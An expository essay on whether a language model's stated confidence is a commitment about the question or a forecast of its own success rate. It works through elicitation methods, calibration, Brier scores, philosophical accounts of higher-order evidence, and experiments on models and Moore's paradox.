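# Verbalized confidence in language models as commitment and as self-prediction

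## What a stated confidence can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. When a user asks how sure it is of an answer, the model will usually produce a number like 90% or a phrase like "almost certain", which researchers call its verbalized confidence. Users and developers use this to decide which answers to trust and which to check. The stated confidence can be a stance on the question or a forecast of how often the model is right, and the two can differ for the same answer.

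In an invented example, a user asks a model when two countries signed a treaty. The model answers 1848 with a stated confidence of 0.9, because what it recalls about the treaty supports that date. An auditor then finds 1,000 earlier answers to similar questions in the model's logs, all with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 700 of them are right. The auditor also asks the model the treaty question 20 more times, each in a new conversation, and 12 of the answers are right.

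The 0.9 expresses how strongly the model's information about the treaty favours 1848. The 0.7 is the share of correct answers among those the model gave at 0.9 on such questions. The 0.6 is how often the model gets this one question right when it starts afresh. Only someone who knows the correct dates can work out the 0.7 or the 0.6. The 0.6 comes from only twenty draws, so its standard error is about 0.11 and chance alone could explain its distance from 0.7. The 0.7 comes from a thousand answers and has a standard error of only about 0.015. Even with more draws, the two figures would measure different things, since a model that is right on 70% of treaty questions may get this particular date right every time or miss it every time.

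### Two readings of the number

On the commitment reading, the 0.9 is the model's stance on whether the treaty dates from 1848. It should be judged against the evidence about the treaty, and whatever the model does next should be consistent with a 0.9 chance that the date is right. On the self-prediction reading, the 0.9 is a forecast of the model's own rate of success and should be judged against its record. The two readings are easy to confuse because both concern whether "1848" is correct.

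The two readings differ in how confidence should change with new information. If the user pastes in a page from a history book that dates the treaty to 1851, that is evidence about the treaty, so on the commitment reading the confidence in 1848 should fall. If the user instead pastes in the auditor's tally of 700 right out of 1,000, the model gets no information about the treaty. But on the self-prediction reading, the tally is about the most relevant thing the model could see, and the 0.9 should become 0.7. It is harder to say whether the tally should also weaken the model's stance on the treaty.

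A success rate also depends on its reference class, the set of cases counted. The auditor chose answers stated at 0.9 on questions of this kind and got 0.7. Repeated attempts at this one question gave 0.6, and a count over everything anyone has ever asked the model would give another figure. A forecast of success is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies the class. The commitment reading may also face this problem, even though it concerns one treaty and one date. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the probability of a proposition can change with how one classifies it, and he finds versions of the problem in subjectivist accounts, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as well as in frequency accounts. In the treaty case, the problem would be whether to classify the recollection as, for example, a recalled date or a recalled date for an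 obscure treaty, which may deserve less trust.

According to Tang's *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (2025), the philosopher Frank Ramsey held something like both ideas in 1926. Ramsey took a belief to be something that would lead to action in suitable circumstances, which is close to the commitment reading. But he also thought that the best degree of confidence in a memory depends on how often memories with that feel turn out to be true. In Tang's example, a person seems to remember having pancakes for breakfast and is 0.9 sure of it. That confidence is reasonable if and only if the memory is true in 90% of the relevant cases, those in which a similar feeling produces the same 0.9. If the auditor's 1,000 answers are the relevant cases, the model's 0.9 about the treaty is too high, however well its recollections fit together this time.

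The readings also differ on what counts as failure. Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 4 for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a blank. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer at 0.9, where it would gain half a point on average, and leave a blank at 0.7, where answering would lose half a point. Now suppose the model is right on 70% of similar questions, but it states 0.9 and leaves this one blank. On the commitment reading, it has failed because it acted against its stated confidence, even though the blank was the better choice given its record. On the self-prediction reading, its only mistake was stating 0.9 instead of 0.7.

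Experimenters can test whether a model acts against its stated confidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives conditions that a model's choices would meet if its stated probability were the belief behind them. On medical diagnosis tasks, the models often violated these conditions, though the strongest ones did so only slightly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason why the fit may be imperfect, which is that the process that produces an action need not first reproduce the stated probability and then apply a decision rule to it. The commitment reading covers much more than readiness to commit, which is a model's measured tendency to submit an answer instead of withholding it.

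In the treaty example, the stance and the forecast are both about whether "1848" is correct. In a weather forecast, they can be about different things. A model that gives rain a 0.3 chance has taken a stance on rain but has not yet given an answer that could be right or wrong. If it must answer yes or no, it will answer "no rain", and it should predict a success rate of 0.7 for that answer. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of experiments on human judgement, separates the two tasks. In one, a person gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that a ready-made statement is true ("Absinthe is a precious stone"), so 0.1 is a confident denial. In the other, the person picks the likelier of two alternatives and then gives the probability that the pick is right, which cannot sensibly be below 0.5, a bare guess. A logged "0.3" is therefore very hard to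 interpret unless the log also records the proposition it belongs to.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) draw a related distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They treat P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, as a question about the world, and P(IK), the probability that the model will answer correctly, as a question about the model.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

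Researchers can assign a language model a numerical confidence in a claim in several ways, and the results may differ. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the main ones with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is and record a reply of "75%" as 0.75. An experimenter can also ask the model 100 times who directed the film and count the replies; 95 replies of "David Fincher" would suggest a confidence of about 0.95. Or the experimenter can present the claim with "True or False?" and record the probability of "True" in the model's output distribution.

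Asking a model how confident it is can leave open whether its reply is a commitment or a self-prediction. The wording of the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, favours neither reading. The prompt shows a model its earlier answer and has it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), according to how likely the answer is to be correct.

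In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) also collected phrases, and they tried two ways of converting them into numbers. The first used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they attached to each phrase. The second used the model's accuracy, on a separate set of questions, when it used that phrase. The survey values are roughly what a phrase commits a speaker to in ordinary usage, and the accuracy values are what it predicts about this particular model. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on science exam questions, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the accuracy values.

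Repeated sampling has a different weakness, because the count depends on the experimenter's settings. A model computes a raw score x for each possible token and then converts the scores to probabilities by the formula p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives 1848 a probability of 0.6 and 1851 a probability of 0.4, treating each date as one token. The probability of 1848 rises to 0.69 at T = 0.5 and drops to 0.55 at T = 2, though the model itself hasn't changed. Keeling and Street think that sampling from the whole distribution at a temperature of 1 removes this distortion, but they still see no established reason why the spread of a model's answers should reveal its degree of belief.

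Agreement among samples is also not the same as correctness. If the treaty dates from 1848, 12 of the auditor's 20 answers are right and agree with the original answer. If it does not, the 12 right answers name another year, so at most eight can agree with the original. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three further answers to each question from each model. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. The study is small, but it is plausible that a model with a firm misconception would repeat it in every sample.

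Token probability usually means the probability the model gives to the words of its own answer. Longer answers look less likely because more probabilities are multiplied together, so the score is often a geometric mean instead. For example, two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used this score with five open models on four sets of questions. They kept every answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability.

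So a model's stated confidence in an answer may be quite different from the token probability it gives that answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, for models that got 16 to 29% of them right. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

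Keeling and Street raise a further doubt that applies to every method. A method could elicit a number with useful properties without measuring a credence, a degree of belief that the model actually has. A developer could train a model to give numbers that match its success rates without any belief behind them, and a model could also produce such numbers by imitating a person whose numbers match. This hardly matters on the self-prediction reading, because a forecast is good if it matches the observed frequencies, but a commitment needs some connection between the number and what the model goes on to do.

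### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if, over the long run, 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that one false statement does not discredit a 0.7, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given 0.7 are true, something is wrong. At 0.9, the treaty model is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. To calculate the expected calibration error for a whole record, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the model had also given 1,000 answers at 0.6, of which 600 were right, its expected calibration error would be (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1.

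Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives three right answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning confidences at random would give 0.5 on average. Halving every confidence in the example would worsen the calibration but not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order.

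In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. Kim and Kang found an average AUROC of 0.702 for stated confidence. Token probability scored 0.568 when they read it after the bare question and 0.757 after the confidence prompt, so which method looked better depended on the prompt used to read token probability, a detail many readers would not notice.

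The Brier score takes account of both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over cases, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the auditor's 1,000 answers score 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. A stated 0.7 on the same answers would have scored 0.21. A stated 0.5, which treats right and wrong as equally likely, would have scored 0.25, the same as the model's 0.9.

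If the true rate is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A score that rewards forecasters for stating their true probability is called a proper scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted such a score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he worried that forecasters facing a badly designed score would hedge or play the system instead of forecasting what they expect.

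Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A model that is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and states 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 0.5, since every right answer ties with every wrong one, and nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Suppose a second model is also right 700 times, but states 0.9 on half the questions and gets 450 of those 500 right, and states 0.5 on the other half and gets 250 right. It is just as well calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.74, and a user who checks the answers marked 0.5 will find 250 of its 300 errors.

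The Brier score picks up the difference, at 0.21 for the model with the constant number and 0.17 for the one that sorts its answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues give a formula that shows where the gain comes from:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + miscalibration − resolution

Here c is the overall share of right answers, miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and c. For both models, c(1 − c) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and miscalibration is zero. Sorting the questions into a 90% group and a 50% group gives a resolution of 0.04.

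Brier made the comparison with ten real rain forecasts, in a period when it rained three times out of ten. Stating a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (The original score adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are double what the modern version would give.)

The constant 0.7 is a correct forecast on the self-prediction reading, as long as the reference class is all of the model's answers. It fails on the commitment reading because it doesn't change with the evidence about any particular question. Tang gives the example of a weather forecaster in Bali who knows that it rains there on, say, 70% of days and reports 0.7 every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but reports 0.7 even on a day when the evidence makes rain almost certain.

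## When judging the question and judging oneself must agree

### Avowal and attribution

A man who wonders whether he trusts his brother can ask himself whether his brother is trustworthy. He can also notice that he always counts the change his brother brings back from the shop. The philosopher Richard Moran calls a statement of belief an avowal if the speaker reaches it by considering the reasons for the belief. A speaker who instead infers the belief from his own behaviour, as an observer would, attributes it to himself.

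Moya (2006) explains in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility* why Moran treats avowal as the basic form of self-knowledge. People who avow a belief take responsibility for it and will give it up if they find good reasons against it. If they merely discover a belief in themselves, as they might discover an obsessive thought, they have no such control over it.

Avowal depends on what Moran calls transparency. From the first-person perspective, asking whether I believe something is equivalent to asking whether it is true. In an example Moran takes from Gareth Evans, someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" will consider the same facts as someone asked "Will there be a third world war?"

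Moya doubts that this explains all of self-knowledge. As Moran accepts, a person can reach a conclusion about the war without reflecting that she now believes it, so deliberation alone can't explain how she knows what she believes. Moya also finds the account less convincing for beliefs that don't come from deliberation. A remembered date is probably one of these, since there is often little to weigh besides the memory.

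The commitment reading treats a model's stated confidence of 0.9 as something like an avowal. The self-prediction reading treats the model as its own observer. To forecast success, the observer has to attribute a belief and also know how often such beliefs turn out to be true.

The two perspectives clash in a sentence that G. E. Moore made famous: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves may be true, and somebody else could naturally say the same about the speaker, but the speaker can't sensibly assert it. Transparency may explain why, since in judging that it is raining the speaker has already settled what to believe. A model could produce a similar sentence about confidence: "I am 90% sure that the treaty dates from 1848, but only 70% of the answers I give at 90% are right." This isn't a contradiction either, and it is less clear that anything is wrong with it.

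### What coherence requires

Probability theory settles part of the matter. Let q be the claim that the treaty dates from 1848, and let P(q) be an agent's credence in q. A principle called Synchronic Reflection states:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

In words, given that my credence in q is now x, my credence in q should be x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, this follows if the agent's credences obey the probability axioms (coherence) and the agent knows perfectly what its credences are. It isn't a law of probability, though it sounds trivial.

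Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in q and is certain that it does. The condition "P(q) = 0.9" then has probability 1, and conditioning on a certainty changes nothing, so P(q | P(q) = 0.9) = P(q) = 0.9. If the agent answers that q is true, its answer is wrong exactly when q is false, so it must give a probability of 0.1 to being wrong. For example, it can't coherently be 0.9 confident that the answer is 1848 and also give its answer "1848" a 0.7 chance of being right. Its commitment and self-prediction are therefore the same number, as long as the prediction is about this one answer.

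The agent can still believe that only 70% of the earlier answers to which it gave 0.9 were right and that the treaty is an exception. But it can't treat every answer as an exception. The expected number of right answers is the sum of their probabilities, so a coherent agent that gives 0.9 to each of 1,000 answers must expect 900 of them to be right. If it forecasts 700, it has to lower its credence in at least some of them.

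Self-doubt makes trouble for this tidy picture. The encyclopedia discusses a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. It seems she should now regard her confidence as too high, which would mean:

P(q | P(q) = x) < x

A coherent agent with perfect self-knowledge can never think that her present confidence is too high. The doctor can't solve this by lowering her confidence until she is happy with it, because she needs a reason to lower it, and her reason is the very thought that coherence rules out. So she can doubt herself incoherently and have a reason to revise, stay coherent and revise for no reason, or ignore the evidence about her lack of sleep. Dropping the assumption of perfect self-knowledge doesn't help much, because people who want to correct their beliefs need a fairly good idea of what those beliefs are.

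One way out is to compare the doctor's credence with the credence an ideally rational person would have in her situation. She can coherently think that the two differ, because they belong to different probability functions, and she can then adopt the ideal one. But nobody can look up what an ideally rational person would believe, whereas the doctor could, at least in principle, look up how often sleepless doctors are right.

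### Correcting confidence by a track record

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, builds a rule on this idea. It uses an objective probability, PR, alongside the agent's credence P. The expression PR(q | P(q) = x) = y means that when the agent's credence in q is x, the objective probability of q is y. The values of y for every x make up the agent's calibration curve. A doctor can coherently believe that her x and her y differ, provided she isn't completely certain of both, because the axioms don't dictate how credences must relate to objective probabilities. Roush's rule, called Cal, supplies the relation:

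P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Cal rests on the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed. If I know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, my credence in heads should be 0.7. In general:

P(q | Ch(q) = y) = y

Here Ch is chance, and Roush extends the principle to other kinds of objective probability. Under the condition in Cal, the agent's credence in q is x, and the objective probability of q, given that credence, is y. The agent seems entitled to infer that the objective probability of q is y, and by the Principal Principle its credence should then be y.

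There is a gap in this argument, as Roush acknowledges. A probability of y given some condition, plus the fact that the condition holds, doesn't strictly imply an unconditional probability of y. Roush closes the gap with a conditional version of the principle, where B can be any condition:

P(q | B and PR(q | B) = y) = y

Replacing B with "P(q) = x" gives Cal directly.

In the treaty example, x is 0.9 and y is 0.7, so the model's credence in 1848 should become 0.7. If Cal is right, the auditor's tally should lower both that credence and the model's forecast about itself by the same amount.

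This application is shakier than the derivation. The auditor found a frequency for a whole class of answers, but Cal needs a probability for this particular claim. The date of a past treaty is already fixed, so the claim's chance of being true, in the ordinary sense, is 0 or 1. PR therefore has to mean something like the frequency of truth among relevantly similar answers, and someone still has to choose the reference class. The Principal Principle also fails if the agent has evidence that bypasses the objective probability, so a model that has since looked up the treaty shouldn't stay at 0.7.

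Cal still uses the model's information about the treaty, because the original credence determines which point on the curve applies. If the model's recollections had supported only 0.6, the relevant record would be its answers at 0.6, and 60% of those might be right. The correction can also go upwards, since an agent that learns it is right 90% of the time when it is 0.7 confident should become more confident.

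An agent will rarely know its own curve exactly. Suppose the treaty model thinks that y is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. Cal gives 0.7 in one case and 0.9 in the other, and the model should take the average, weighted by how likely it considers each:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8

If the model were three times as confident in the 0.7 figure, the result would be 0.75. In the quiz that deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, the break-even point is exactly 0.8, so even slight evidence about the model's record could decide whether it should answer a question about a treaty.

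Roush also works through a case in which the agent has only a vague idea of what might be wrong. A pilot calculates, with 99% confidence, that she has enough fuel to go fifty miles further than planned. Then she notices that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. She thinks there is a 50% chance that her 0.99 is reliable. If it isn't, she has no idea what the right figure is, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. Her new credence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

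The same doubt would lower an initial 0.7 to 0.6 and leave a 0.5 unchanged. These results depend a lot on what the pilot assumes about her possible errors. If she thought she could only be slightly off, her credence would move much less.

Evidence about the question can also make a track record almost irrelevant. Roush borrows an example in which two equally reliable friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one confidently says they owe $500 each. Unless the restaurant is far more expensive than it looks, $500 is very unlikely to be right, whoever says it and however sure they are, so the other friend has hardly any reason to change her answer.

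### Should a track record outweigh the evidence?

Philosophers call the auditor's tally higher-order evidence, because it is about how reliable the model's judgement is and has no direct bearing on the treaty. It is also specific to one agent. The doctor's lack of sleep gives her a reason to doubt her diagnosis, but gives none to a rested colleague who reached the same diagnosis from the same tests. This is why philosophers disagree about how much such evidence should count.

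Roger White discussed, without fully endorsing, a rule now usually called guess calibration. Under this rule, people's confidence in a conclusion should equal their expected reliability, meaning how likely they were to get the question right. The rule is appealing because it treats people like any other instrument. If a thermometer that is right half the time reads 53 degrees, and there is no other evidence, one should be 50% confident that it is 53 degrees.

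The rule only works if people estimate their reliability without relying on the reasoning they are checking. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The pilot then argues that there is enough fuel, that this is what she concluded, and that she must therefore have been right this time. This is like checking a thermometer against its own reading, because she assumes her conclusion is true in order to show that she reached it correctly.

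Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, object that guess calibration is too lenient. In their example, an anaesthesiologist, Anton, must choose between dose A and dose B. He correctly concludes that the medical evidence supports B. The hospital chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food, and says that doctors in this condition pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary, but Anton cannot know that. His colleague Anna has the same medical evidence and hears the same story, but she has wrongly concluded that the evidence supports A.

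Under guess calibration, Anton should be 0.6 confident in B and Anna should be 0.6 confident in A, and both are then fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz think this ignores the obvious difference that only Anton read the evidence correctly. The problem is worse for someone with no reason for self-doubt. If the evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8 and she misreads it as supporting the opposite to degree 0.8, her mistaken confidence still counts as rational under guess calibration.

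Their alternative is evidential calibration. The expected reliability still sets the level of confidence, but the confidence is in whichever answer the evidence favours. Anton and Anna should both be 0.6 confident in B, even though Anna guessed A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Anna would have a hard time following this rule. She thinks the evidence favours A, and a 60% success rate gives her no way to discover that it favours B. A defender can reply that the rule describes what her evidence supports, whether or not she can see it. But that reply raises White's earlier question of why the evidence should determine the answer but not the level of confidence.

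Under evidential calibration, the strength of the evidence also makes no difference. Anton ends up at 0.6 whether his medical evidence supported B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz defend this by pointing to mathematics, where a conclusion can have extremely strong support even though the long calculation behind it is easy to doubt. This is a fair point about calculations, but it gives the evidence a rather small role.

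Schoenfield turns these difficulties into a dilemma. If people should be as confident in their own judgements as they expect those judgements to be reliable, it is too easy to be rational. For example, a department announces that all talks at three o'clock on Wednesdays will be about epistemology. A philosopher firmly concludes that the next epistemology talk must be at three on a Wednesday. Her inference is fallacious, but her confidence counts as rational under this rule because she has an excellent record of understanding announcements. Restricting the rule to people with positive evidence of their reliability would change little, because most people have plenty of such evidence for everyday questions.

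A weaker rule would make this kind of calibration necessary for rational belief but not sufficient. Then the philosopher would be irrational whatever she did, because the recommended confidence would still rest on a fallacy and any other would break the rule. Schoenfield argues that this can't be right in general. Someone may misread the weather evidence and then learn from an infallible oracle that the evidence supports rain. Everything she knows now points to rain, so it would be very odd if no belief about the weather were rational for her.

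Sliwa and Horowitz take the other option and set confidence in whatever the evidence supports equal to expected reliability. Schoenfield objects that this gives up the comparison with thermometers, because nobody thinks a thermometer that is right half the time should make us 50% confident in whatever the temperature actually is.

It can also lead people to correct the same error twice. Suppose a parent is 0.8 confident that her child will win a dance competition, and then learns that her confidence in her children is always 0.2 too high. She can infer that her evidence supports 0.6. But if she followed a rule to set her confidence 0.2 below what her evidence supports, she would end up at 0.4.

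Cal avoids double correction because it starts from the credence the agent actually has. Anna can also act on it, by lowering her confidence in A. But this puts Cal close to guess calibration, since Anna can satisfy it with 0.6 confidence in the wrong dose. Roush's assumptions allow that she broke some other requirement when she misread the evidence. Whether she did depends on whether rationality requires people to get the evidence right or only to follow their own view of it, which is an older dispute.

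Schoenfield suggests resolving the problem by treating calibration as a principle of reasoning, which tells people what to do once they have reached a judgement, rather than as a standard for beliefs. Whether their beliefs fit the evidence is a separate question, mostly of interest to someone assessing them from outside. This division seems sensible for the treaty example. A model that has reached 0.9 and sees the auditor's tally should move to 0.7, even though a historian with the same information about the treaty could still judge that that information supported 0.9.

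Some philosophers reject calibration and hold that Anton should stay with what his medical evidence supports, a view called steadfastness. One argument for it is that the requirement to believe what the evidence supports still applies when someone has reason to think he has broken it. Another is about relevance, and can be illustrated with an example from Schoenfield (2018), *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*. A pilot, Aisha, has dials and maps that support, to degree 0.99, the conclusion that she has enough fuel, but pilots at her altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time. A steadfaster will question whether Aisha's mental state has anything to do with the amount of fuel in the tank.

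Accuracy also seems to favour steadfastness. If Aisha succeeds in following her evidence, her expected Brier score is about 0.01, because 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099. If she changes her confidence to 0.5, her score will be 0.25 whatever happens. Schoenfield shows that steadfastness has this advantage quite generally when we compare the results of actually conforming to each policy.

But a pilot who plans to follow the evidence may fail to do so. If half of the pilots who make this plan end up 0.99 confident in the wrong conclusion, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.49. For a plan to settle on 0.5, it would still be 0.25. Schoenfield proposes judging policies as plans to make, and by that standard calibration does better. This seems the better comparison for an agent that can't check whether it has read its evidence correctly. Steadfastness is a good standard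 for an outsider who can check.

A steadfaster also has to say what Anton should think about his own reading of the evidence. Anton could be sure that he read it correctly, but then he would be ignoring the chef. Or he could be highly confident that B is the right dose while being only 0.6 confident that his evidence supports B, which philosophers call level-splitting. This is coherent, since a dose can be right even if the evidence doesn't support it. But Anton would be giving dose B while thinking that he may well have no good reason to.

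Level-splitting also lets people credit themselves with a good track record they haven't checked. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton working out doses for one patient after another. If he is highly confident of each answer, he can count nearly all of them as right. He can then conclude, without checking any dose independently, that he is much better than 60% reliable and that the mushrooms can't have affected him. Under evidential calibration, he would be only 0.6 confident in each answer and would expect about 60% of them to be right. A language model that graded its past answers by its own confidence in them would make the same mistake as Anton.

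None of these views works well for an agent that has reason to doubt all its reasoning, including its reasoning about its own reliability. Such an agent would have to correct each of its corrections, perhaps without reaching a stable result. Sliwa and Horowitz leave this puzzle unsolved. It is less of a worry for a model that has an auditor's tally of its record than for one that has to guess it.

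### Whether a model has credences to commit to

All of these rules assume that the agent has credences, and it isn't obvious that a language model does. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute a confidence to a model usually mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that the usual ways of measuring credences may fail even if models have them.

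They argue for the literal interpretation by elimination. A researcher who says a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* can't just be describing the probability of the next token, because the claim is about a film and its director. She might mean only that she can get a useful 75% out of the model. But many researchers in this area say they want honest models, and they worry about models that merely imitate a calibrated person. This worry makes sense only if they think the model has its own confidence to report.

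The evidence that models have credences is weaker. Keeling and Street use "credences" to mean mental states that, together with preferences, cause and explain behaviour. They set aside models' own reports, since models learn to imitate people who talk about being confident. They think it more promising to ask whether credences would best explain what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space and describing it afterwards. Researchers have also trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. But Keeling and Street point out that a state that correlates with truth need not be a belief, and that even a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

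Their doubts about measurement apply even if models do have credences. Since sampling is random, a single "75%" is one of several numbers the model might have given. Token probabilities have a different problem. They apply to strings of text, while a credence applies to a proposition, which many strings can express.

These doubts matter much more for Synchronic Reflection than for Cal. Synchronic Reflection is about an agent's credences, so it doesn't apply to a system that has none. But a user can apply a version of Cal to the model from outside, as she could to a thermometer. If answers stated at 0.9 are right 70% of the time, and the user knows nothing else about the treaty, she should be 0.7 confident in the answer 1848, whether or not the model believes anything.

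Experiments on Moore's paradox test whether models understand that an assertion commits the speaker to a belief. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. The paper paired each of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", with three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moorean), "but that's okay" (harmless) and "but it isn't" (contradictory). The models judged whether each sentence made sense if someone called Robin said it sincerely.

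Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences mostly made no difference, so the models weren't just reacting to familiar wording.

The researchers then put the same sentence in a different situation, where Robin was a pupil who had to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Reading a line aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it, so "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" makes sense there. The models' acceptance of it rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For the harmless sentence, acceptance rose by only 6 and 15 points. When the first half of a Moorean sentence wasn't on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without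 it. So most of the models distinguished asserting something from merely saying the words.

It is less clear whether the models reached that result by reasoning about what Robin believed. In another experiment, they rated how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 different situations. Separately, they rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation, given what Robin had said. In one situation, Robin had good evidence for a claim but believed the opposite. Most of the models rated Robin as likely to deny the claim in that situation and unlikely to utter the Moorean sentence. Yet when given the Moorean sentence, many of the same models rated that situation as likely.

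Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Zheng and colleagues counted how often a model accepted situations as explanations when it would not expect the Moorean sentence in them. Depending on the model family, the rate was 2 to 34% without reasoning and 27 to 58% with it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and apply it as a rule. This is plausible, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and larger models may behave differently.

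A model that states 0.9 confidence may be vouching for its answer, or it may be producing the kind of number that usually appears there, much as Robin reads out a line in the worksheet case without believing it. These experiments can't be used to distinguish the two, because their questions were about Robin's statements and not the models' own.

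## Second-order calibration and what it adds

The auditor found that 70% of the answers the treaty model gave with 0.9 confidence were right. The model may have a 70% chance of being right on each question, or it may always get 70% of the questions right and always miss the rest. The auditor needs two answers per question to tell these cases apart, because a log with only one looks the same in both.

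### Two sets of questions with the same average

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.5 on every question in two sets. In the coin-flip set, it gets each question right half the time across repeated new conversations. In the all-or-nothing set, it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. In each set, half of its answers are right, so its calibration is perfect, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.25.

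Asking each question twice separates the sets:

| Result of two independent answers | Coin-flip set | All-or-nothing set |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the model has a chance p of answering a particular question correctly, two independent answers are both right with probability p². The average of p² over a set is the square of the average p plus the variance of p, which gives:

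variance of p = P(both right) − (average success rate)²

For the coin-flip set this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the all-or-nothing set it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

If a user can check answers, for example by running a piece of code, a second attempt at a coin-flip question raises the chance of at least one right answer from 0.5 to 0.75. A second attempt at an all-or-nothing question doesn't raise the chance at all. But better confidence would help much more in the all-or-nothing set, where confidence of 1 on the questions the model can answer and 0 on the rest would give a Brier score of 0. In the coin-flip set, 0.5 is already the best forecast for every question.

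If confidence is read as self-prediction, 0.5 correctly forecasts the model's accuracy on each set as a whole, but it correctly forecasts the success rate over repeated attempts at a single question only in the coin-flip set. If the model also gave the variance, the user would know how far the success rates on single questions lie from the average.

The variance adds much less on the commitment reading. A claim about the date of a past treaty is already either true or false, so the variance among such claims that are true with frequency m is always m(1 − m), or 0.09 at m = 0.9. Anyone who knows m can calculate it.

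The mathematical work on this subject mostly concerns outcomes such as the label a randomly chosen person will give an image. Applying it to whether a model's next answer will be right is only an illustration. The variance would also depend on the experimenter's settings. At a temperature close to zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so in almost any set of questions, it gets each one either nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

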